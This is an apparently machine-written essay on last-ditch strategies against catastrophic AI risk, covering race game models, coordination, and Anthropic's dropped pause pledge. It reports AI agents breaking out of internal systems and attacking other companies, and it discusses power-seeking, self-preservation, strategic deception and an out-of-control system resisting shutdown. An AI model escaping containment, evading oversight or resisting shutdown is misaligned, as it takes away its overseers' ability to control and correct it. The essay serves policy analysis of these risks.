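# Last-Ditch Strategies for Reducing Catastrophic AI Risk

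## What counts as a last-ditch strategy

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. Most work on this risk aims to prevent the harm well in advance, through safety research, testing and law. Last-ditch strategies are those people turn to when they think that such work will fall short or arrive too late, and that no single company or state can stop dangerous AI from being built. The main one is a final attempt to get the major developers and states to halt or slow down together.

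Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Safeguards may still keep a misaligned system under control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. The paper's main concern is a system that seeks power. Resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently goal-directed system would tend to pursue them.

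Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In recursive self-improvement, AI does much of the work of building its own more capable successors. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), a plea to people at frontier AI companies, warns that this process could produce models too powerful for anyone to understand, test or control.

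*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) gives a short history of AI's rapid progress over the past two years. In 2025 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, learned to do software work that takes a programmer hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. Starting in May, agents at OpenAI broke out of the company's internal systems and reached the internet, and in July they attacked other companies. The three writers campaign for a ban, but the incidents are on record with the companies involved, and none was a catastrophe. In the autumn the heads of several frontier developers called for a slowdown.

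### The definition

A strategy is last-ditch when the better options look out of reach, it is unlikely to succeed, and it probably cannot be repeated.

Whether better options are out of reach is a matter of judgement. Two people can agree on every detail of a plan and still disagree about whether it is last-ditch, because one of them thinks there is time for something better. A plan with a low chance of success can still be worth trying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that efforts to slow AI should be judged by how much they change the odds, what success would be worth, and what else the same effort could achieve (Carlsmith 2026, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*).

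An attempt may be unrepeatable because it uses up something hard to regain, such as a developer's lead over its rivals, or because the dangerous system arrives before anyone can try again. Failure can also make later attempts harder. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. A pause might come too early and look pointless, so that people refuse a later one that would have helped. Or calls for a pause might be ignored and no catastrophe follow, which would discredit the people who gave the warning.

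A last-ditch strategy differs from a contingency plan and from a precaution. A contingency plan prepares for an event that may never come, and it can have excellent odds. Carlsmith proposes one when he calls for governments and companies to start "building the brakes", meaning the capacity to restrain AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears. Trying to use that capacity years later, when it is only half built and rivals are unwilling to slow down, could well be last-ditch. People take a precaution while good options remain, usually because its burden is small compared with the harm it guards against. For example, a developer might delay a release by a month for extra testing, and it can do the same with its next model.

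Incremental regulation gradually adds rules, such as disclosure, testing and audits, while development continues. These rules are hard to time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. But legislators can usually amend a poor rule. People who turn to a last-ditch strategy think there is no time left for such trial and error.

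### What "infeasible" can mean

The claim that prevention is infeasible has at least three meanings, and people often slide between them.

"Last-ditch" may mean that nobody could prevent dangerous AI, even if every government and company acted together. This would be true if an unstoppable system were already running, but it could also happen gradually. Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which a pause holds only until superintelligence can run on consumer-grade hardware, at which point nobody could govern it.

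It may mean that prevention is impossible for any one actor. If one company or state stops developing AI, others can continue. The means of prevention exist, but no single party has enough of them.

"Last-ditch" may also mean that prevention is possible but politically unlikely, because the parties who could achieve it together will probably not act. Carlsmith gives reasons to think they have the means. The supply of advanced AI chips depends on a handful of companies, such as ASML and TSMC, which gives determined governments a point of control. Carlsmith also borrows a comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million personnel and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The comparison shows that states can act on this scale, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so against a danger that many of their leaders do not believe in.

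A final coordination attempt can work only by changing what several parties do. If no one can prevent the catastrophe, it would happen even if every party signed and kept an agreement. If prevention is impossible only for an actor working alone, joint action is what is missing. If prevention is politically unlikely, the attempt has poor but nonzero odds. So only the second and third meanings leave room for a final coordination attempt. Someone who treats "this will probably not happen" as if it meant "nothing could work" has dismissed the attempt without an argument.

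The answer may also depend on how long prevention has to last. Carlsmith doubts that any restraint could hold for decades, because research on better algorithms is hard to monitor and steadily reduces the computing power a violator needs. But he estimates that controls on computing power could hold for at least a few years. Someone could therefore consistently believe that preventing superintelligence for thirty years is impossible and that delaying it for three is only unlikely.

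### Three test cases

Take first a company that pauses alone. If it is well ahead and slows down to spend its lead on safety work, this is a precaution. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive, partly because it expires by itself once a competitor catches up. It has a modest aim and a fair chance of achieving it. The case changes if the company sees no better option, gives up its place at the frontier and hopes against the odds that others will follow. It cannot easily win that place back, so this pause is last-ditch. There is also a pause out of conscience, where the company's leaders refuse to take part in something they think could kill everyone, whatever others do. That may be admirable, but if they expect no effect on the danger it is hard to call it a strategy for reducing risk. (Anthropic once pledged to pause under certain conditions and has since dropped the pledge.)

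A treaty between the United States and China, signed after a serious AI accident, mostly doesn't count as a last-ditch strategy, though it looks like the standard example. If the accident has frightened both governments into serious talks, a better option is available again and success is no longer so unlikely. The two sides can also amend a treaty or start with something small. Bostrom suggests suspending large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle. The term better describes efforts to secure the treaty before the accident, when hardly anyone expected one. It would also apply to signing the treaty if both governments believed that superintelligence was only months away and that there would be no second round of talks. One has to judge the odds as they stood when the attempt began, because any success looks more likely afterwards.

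The remaining case is an attempt to shut down an AI that is already out of control. Whether it is a last-ditch strategy depends on how much control has been lost. Uuk and colleagues report a scheme that grades loss of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. In "bounded" loss of control, the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it, so a shutdown is an emergency response with decent odds, and operators can try again if the first attempt fails. In "strict" loss of control, the harm is both severe and persistent. A shutdown attempt then has all the features of a last-ditch strategy, especially if the system resists and the first failure gives it time to spread. But it is not a final coordination attempt in the sense above, because the dangerous system already exists and cooperation can no longer prevent its creation. Last-ditch strategies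 therefore include more than attempts to agree on a halt.

### How far opinion divides

Many people reject the premise. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026), a psychologist and long-standing sceptic of AI doomsday scenarios, responds to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, accepts that there is a risk but sees no realistic path to extinction for at least the next three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, but Decker says the views are independent. On either view, a last-ditch strategy is at best premature.

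At the other end, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, does not claim that the figure is precise. It reflects several basic disputes about AI that Irving thinks nobody will settle before it is too late to change course, so the essay calls for a pause now. *The problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. The main way it sees to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence at all, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves.

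The experimental evidence does not decide between these camps. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Many of the experiments took place in artificial settings, and the systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. A sceptic can fairly call the case unproven, but the review does not show that the risk is small.

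Some people also take the danger very seriously but think ordinary prevention can still work. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. A final attempt at coordination might seek a very similar ban, but its supporters would see it as the last chance to act rather than as a normal political campaign.

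### The case against never building superintelligence

Another group fears that the halt itself would do harm, and Bostrom gives the most developed version of this argument. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

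The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Suppose that people now alive have on average 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises expected lifespan whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If the medicine added only 20 years, *x* would have to be below one in three.

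This comparison covers only people who already exist. Carlsmith regards leaving out future generations as a glaring moral omission, and Bostrom, in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says that determining the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

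Even on its own terms, though, the argument against *never* is not an argument against *later*. A further model in Bostrom's paper lets safety work reduce the danger over time. With *p* as the risk at the start, *r* as the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ as the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the delay that gives existing people the most expected years is

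*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 0.025 and *m*₁ at about 0.0007. If the starting risk is 50%, which is Irving's figure, and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is a little over seven years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. If the risk starts below that level, the best delay is zero. So readers who accept the whole framework but share Irving's estimate should want quite a long delay. Bostrom himself advises moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment.

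The disagreement is then largely about whether a halt would ever end. Bostrom worries that a strict global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, and that each generation of officials might put off the launch. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that current progress depends on a surge of investment and would be hard to restart if a pause broke the momentum. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent halt almost baffling, and compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Grace argues that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters say.

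Supporters of a halt generally don't want to give up superintelligence for good either. Carlsmith thinks that never developing it would be "a serious mistake", but also that permanent restraint won't be an option, because real restraint will be too leaky. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, also seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Carlsmith's point about leaks has some merit, because the fear of a permanent halt is strongest for a tightly enforced global agreement, which looks like the hardest kind to get.

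Some people whom superintelligence might have saved would die during even a temporary halt. Ralston replies that specialised systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, can save lives without superintelligence, though Carlsmith suspects that narrower systems would give up more of the benefits than their advocates hope. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* recommends brain preservation as a better bet for the dying than a rogue superintelligence. Carlsmith, however, puts the chance of successful revival well below one half. People would die because of a halt, and the case for one depends on how much danger it removes each year it lasts.

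## Why a single developer or state may be unable to stop alone

How much danger a halt removes depends on who joins it. Unilateral restraint means that one developer or state stops or slows down regardless of what the others do. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer.

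Premise 1: If one developer or state stops, the others will continue.

Premise 2: The systems the others build will be as dangerous as the ones the party that stopped would have built.

Premise 3: Whoever stops loses influence over the outcome.

Conclusion: Stopping alone does not lower the total risk.

All three premises are open to dispute, and so is the step from them to the conclusion.

### Objections and replies

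The main objection to "others will continue" is that what they do depends partly on what the first developer or state does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too, and that people may overestimate what the winner gains. If so, rivals are hurrying partly in response to that state, and they might hurry less if it slowed down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates how rivals would respond if one lab nearly stopped capability research. In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, and while they race each puts 50% into capability research. When one lab cuts that share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The response also depends on the size of the commercial prize. If the prize is small compared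 with what a lab would be worth without it, rivals respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. Investors add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, and describes such money as a bet on speed.

Even if the others continue with equally dangerous systems, two dangerous projects still seem better than three. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe when three labs race, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When one lab slows, the chance falls to 57%. This is an illustration, not an estimate, and most of the fall comes from assuming that each lab carries a third of the danger. Removing one lab's share would lower the figure to about 61% even if the other two labs didn't change their pace.

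Someone who thinks the danger comes from whichever system first crosses some threshold will reject that assumption, because if one lab stops, another will cross the threshold anyway. They may add that the developers most willing to stop are probably the most careful, so their exit would leave the field more reckless. The labs in Gan's model are identical, so it cannot settle this point.

The effect of stopping also depends on who stops. If the leader stops, the first dangerous system arrives later by roughly the length of its lead, but a company in third place that stops causes no such delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a leader can pause for about 12 months before a follower overtakes it, though its model assumes a 12-month catch-up time, so this is hardly independent evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that even an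 extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He has coordinated slowing in mind, but an extra year would be just as useful if the leader stopped alone.

A pause might be the most influential thing a company ever does. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research blog of the GovAI institute, that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signalled that the company takes the risks seriously, and could have galvanised others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company which is not in the lead can still pull others towards better safety practices, though less powerfully.

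The reply is that a company can send this signal only once. After it stops, the models it can study fall further and further behind the newest ones, and Amodei compares safety research on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A state that stops could lose more than influence, because its rival may gain military superiority.

Even if all three premises hold, they better support the conclusion that stopping alone lowers the risk by less than one would hope than the conclusion that it does not lower the risk at all. In Gan's calibration, a common rule that binds all three labs brings the chance of catastrophe down to 6%, and one lab's restraint achieves 27% of that reduction, or 18 percentage points. If those numbers are right, one company's restraint would have an enormous benefit, but it is harder to say whether any company would choose it, given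 what it would have to give up.

### A two-player game

Suppose two developers, or two states, each choose between stopping and racing. If both stop, each gets 5. If only one races, it wins 10 and the one that stopped gets 1. If both race, each expects 5, because either might win. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, so each payoff must be multiplied by the chance of avoiding one, which is 1 when both stop.

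The best choice then depends on how likely a catastrophe is with one racer and with two.

| Chance of catastrophe (one racer / two racers) | Both stop | Race while the other stops | Stop while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.4 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 0.6 / 0.7 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 / 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

With chances of 0.3 and 0.4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing brings 7 instead of 5 against a rival that stops, and 3 instead of 0.7 against a rival that races. Both players therefore race and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both stopped.

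With 0.6 and 0.7, the best choice is to do whatever the other does. Stopping beats racing against a rival that stops (5 against 4), and racing beats stopping against a rival that races (1.5 against 0.4). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. If *q* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is better when

5*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) > 4*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*),

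which means when *q* is above about 52%.

If the probability of catastrophe is 0.6 with one racer and 0.95 with two, a player does better by stopping even if the other is determined to race. Stopping gives a payoff of 0.4, while joining in gives 0.25 because a second racer makes catastrophe almost certain.

This last case is hard to reach. With these payoffs, a player facing a racer does better by stopping only if a second racer would cut the chance of survival to less than a fifth of what it is with one. If one racer creates as much danger as two, stopping is never the better choice against a racer, even when catastrophe is 99% likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) generalises this into the fatalistic result that the size of the disaster has no bearing on whether to wait, because the catastrophe term is identical in every player's payoff and so cancels out.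 But the term cancels only if the danger is there whatever the player does. In the game above, a player whose rival has stopped can remove the danger by stopping too, so the size of the danger matters a great deal.

So which game the players are in depends on how dangerous they believe racing is. Disagreement between them makes matters worse. Suppose one player puts the two probabilities of catastrophe at 0.3 and 0.4, and the other puts them at 0.6 and 0.7. The optimist will race regardless. The pessimist knows this and does better by racing too, so one optimist is enough to start a race that the other player thinks has a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe.

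The payoffs here count only each player's own interests. In every row, stopping alone makes catastrophe less likely, so a player who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would always stop. The game explains why a self-interested player might refuse to stop alone, but it does not show that stopping alone would be useless.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

In the game above, the players can only race or stop, but most real decisions are about how many precautions to take while racing. The classic model of that choice is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score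 wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so when *e* is 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes disaster likelier by *ε*. Gain and loss balance when

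*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them and when they dislike each other more. They take more when *μ* is large, because then skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

In Armstrong and colleagues' founding model of the AI race, with full enmity between teams and *μ* at 1.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with three teams and 25% with two. One team dropping out of a three-way race therefore halves the danger without any agreement from the others, which counts against the claim that stopping alone achieves nothing. The usual reply is that the team that stops may be the one that would have been careful regardless. The model can't test this, because all its teams draw their capabilities in the same way and follow the same rule. Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams make the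 race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough.

The model's best-known result is that more information about capabilities can increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team will cut corners on safety to compensate. If every team also knows every other's, the leader keeps only as much safety as its advantage over the runner-up allows (the gap divided by *e*), so a close race is more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 25% when teams know no one's capability, including their own, to 50% when they know their own, and about 52% when they know everyone's.

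Disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But as Armstrong and colleagues point out, if teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' can sometimes reduce the risk, provided the rivals don't hate each other. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Their summary that the danger increases with how much teams know is therefore a little too strong.

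### Models in which rivals can respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g*, while a firm at full speed advances at a speed of 1. Once the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

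Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they mainly study keeps both at a safe pace permanently. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. This matches the pattern in the table but comes from a much richer model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar pattern in its simplest game, where unsafe development is the only stable outcome if the risk is below about 0.52, safe development is the only one above about 0.92, and both are stable in between. In the paper's experiment, players who fell behind chose unsafe development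 more often.

The middle region matters most for a developer thinking of slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and set the hazard at 0.9. A leader that slows down against a rival that never will earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it earns if it races. If the rival instead intends to match the slower pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown puts both firms on a permanently safe path. The result of the leader's slowdown therefore depends entirely on the follower's plans.

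Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion about information. They suppose that a firm can see its rival's progress only after a delay, as when companies keep their best models internal. Pacing then becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. The two results are compatible because teams in the older model cannot respond to a rival's move, so knowing that the race is close only tempts them to cut corners. When firms can respond, each needs to see what the other is doing before it can safely hold back. Gan supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

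Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. They allow losing control to be much worse than losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues also treat disaster as the worst outcome, but at full enmity they count defeat as equally bad. The 2026 paper describes four "worlds". In one, both states race; in another, both pause; in a third, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. The fourth, "Subversion", can arise only when the states are unequal. The leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway, and the state behind races because this is its one chance to win. This is perhaps the most worrying case for a leader thinking of stopping alone, since its own caution gives the other state that chance.

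A state's choice in this model depends on the danger it perceives, and Roussel and colleagues think perceived danger is rising. They cite polls and open letters by researchers. In one poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is decent evidence of how the public sees the danger, but much weaker evidence of how the few officials who would decide see it. Roussel and colleagues also say there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

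### The Manhattan Trap

Many people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence accept that it is dangerous, but think it would be worse if China built it first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. It argues that anyone who holds these assumptions should fear the race itself.

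If superintelligence can defeat any army and disable a nuclear deterrent, a rival that sees an American project nearing completion faces a threat to its existence, and has good reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then there is no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

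A state that gets past this point still has to control what it builds. An advantage over every army and every competing AI system implies a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to adapt methods of control. If those methods fail, the state faces a system stronger than its own armed forces. If they work, the few people in charge of the system have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which threatens the liberal democracy the state is meant to defend.

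Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, two states that hold back get 10 each and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance (about 11%) that the other will. In the 0.6 and 0.7 game, the threshold was 52%. Both are assurance games, but the 0.6 and 0.7 game requires much more trust, and the difference comes entirely from how bad the players think racing is.

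The argument applies only to those who hold both assumptions, which excludes a company racing for market share and a government that expects superintelligence to bring a useful but not decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman also give an example that shows how easily a state can avoid the argument's conclusion. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will go ahead. This reasoning treats China's 20% as fixed. An agreement could change it, but a government acting alone may well assume it is fixed.

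The Manhattan Trap gives a reason to think that joint restraint would be stable once both sides expected it. It does not show that a state should stop by itself, because in the trust dilemma a state that holds back while the other races gets the worst payoff.

### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, acted on this kind of reasoning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each would require. According to Williams and Freund, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

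Even the first version of the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made this exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund note that many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

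Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the pledge. It separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Existing safeguards stay in place, including those against chemical and biological weapons, but protection against theft of a model by a hostile state becomes a recommendation. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do.

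In the policy, Anthropic gives a collective-action problem as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do the safety research they do now. This repeats the argument from the start of this section and adds the claim that the developer that stops is safer than those that continue. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

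In the announcement that came with the policy, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons: tests often cannot show whether a model has passed a threshold, which makes it hard to persuade anyone else to act; the political climate has turned against regulation; and a company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. The last reason is an odd defence of dropping the pledge, because a company that cannot make a model safe enough can still decline to build it, and the pledge was meant for exactly that situation. The case for dropping it therefore rests mainly on the claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe.

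An obvious criticism is that this reasoning serves the company's own interests. Any developer at the frontier can use it, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. It also requires each company to judge itself more responsible than its competitors, which most companies readily do. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. It was responding to Amodei's September essay, not to the policy change, but the point applies to both. The claim that others would set the pace is also least convincing when the company making it is in the lead.

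Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, as Anthropic says, the company should push harder for regulation. They still support the change, because they never thought a pause was likely and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

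The argument could be correct even though it suits Anthropic. One fair test is whether the company also accepts the parts that go against its interests, and its record on this since February is mixed. Amodei called in September for frontier companies to slow down together, and in a November essay outlined legislation that would require it. Both proposals partly answer the criticism about regulation. But the only step in the September plan that Anthropic took on alone was to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which lets them check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down but does not itself slow development. In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei did not say what level of danger would meet that condition, so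 the decision is left to the company.

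## When an attempt that will probably fail is worth making

Anthropic dropped its pledge because it expected pausing alone to do more harm than good. A final attempt at coordination raises a similar worry, since it will probably fail and might make matters worse. Whether a plan with a one-in-twenty chance of success is worth attempting depends on what happens if it fails and on what the same people could do instead.

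### The test

Let *r*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if nobody makes the attempt, *r*₁ the risk if it succeeds, and *r*₂ the risk if it backfires, meaning that it leaves the risk higher than before. The chance of success is *p* and the chance of backfire is *q*. In all other cases the attempt fails and changes nothing. Finally, let *f* be the risk reduction forgone elsewhere, which is what the same money, effort and goodwill would have achieved if people had spent them on something else. The attempt is worth making if

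*p*(*r*₀ − *r*₁) > *q*(*r*₂ − *r*₀) + *f*.

Suppose that some companies and officials are considering a last public push for a joint halt to AI development. They estimate a 45% risk of catastrophe without the push. The push has a 5% chance of success, which would lower the risk to 7%. Some risk would remain because developers might evade the halt or it might end too soon. The push also has a 10% chance of backfiring, which would raise the risk to 60%, perhaps because only the careful developers stop or because talk of a halt frightens governments into hurrying. These numbers are only illustrative.

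The expected reduction in risk is 5% of 38 points, or 1.9 points. The expected increase is 10% of 15 points, or 1.5. The net reduction is 0.4 points before subtracting *f*. So an attempt that is twice as likely to backfire as to succeed can still be worth making, because success would remove much more risk than a backfire would add. With about 8 billion people alive, 0.4 points is equivalent to 32 million lives in expectation. But if the same effort would have removed half a point of risk elsewhere, the attempt is not worth making.

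The result is also fragile, as a few changes to the inputs show.

| Change to the example | Gain | Loss | Net, before *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 1.50 | +0.40 |
| *q* is 5% | 1.90 | 0.75 | +1.15 |
| *q* is 13% | 1.90 | 1.95 | −0.05 |
| *p* is 3% | 1.14 | 1.50 | −0.36 |
| *r*₀ is 50% | 2.15 | 1.00 | +1.15 |
| *r*₀ is 33% | 1.30 | 2.70 | −1.40 |

The attempt is no longer worth making once *q* passes about 12.7%, and nobody can tell a 10% chance of backfire from a 13% one. These inputs therefore don't settle whether to make the attempt.

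The calculation is more useful for improving the attempt. Halving the chance of backfire adds 0.75 points, about as much as raising the chance of success from 5% to 7%. It may well be easier to design an attempt that fails harmlessly than to win over another government.

The test compares making the attempt with not making it, and does not determine whether to act now or wait for better odds. An attempt has a large *f* if it would prevent a later attempt with better odds or take people away from promising work on incremental regulation.

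### "We are probably doomed, so any gamble is justified"

This inference is partly right. The higher *r*₀ is, the less a backfire can increase the risk, and if catastrophe were certain, the loss term would be zero. Any attempt with some chance of success would then be worth making, provided the effort had no better use.

When catastrophe is likely but not certain, the remaining chance of survival is worth protecting because so little of it is left. Suppose the risk is 95%, and a gamble has a one in a thousand chance of reducing it to 7% and a 10% chance of eliminating any chance of survival. On average, the gamble adds 0.09 percentage points to the chance of survival and takes away 0.5, so it does more than five times as much harm as good.

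Even someone certain of catastrophe would have to choose between gambles, and the inference doesn't help them choose. The test also leaves out every outcome except catastrophe. A desperate plan can seriously harm people in the years they have left, whether or not the catastrophe comes.

### Gambling for resurrection

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models a head of state who knows more about a foreign conflict than the public does. The public cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision, so it judges the leader by the result. The threat of removal deters reckless wars, but it also encourages a losing leader to fight on, because stopping means losing office while continuing might still bring victory. This "gambling for resurrection" prolongs wars that a well-informed public would end.

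Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that the same thing can happen when everyone is fully informed. They represent the outcome of a war as a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the leader stays in office if at least half of the *n* people whose support matters remain loyal. The chance of this is roughly Φ[√*n*(*x* − ½)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *n* is 200, a certain outcome of 0.4 gives the leader about an 8% chance of staying in office. A coin toss between 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average outcome for the country but gives the leader a 46% chance.

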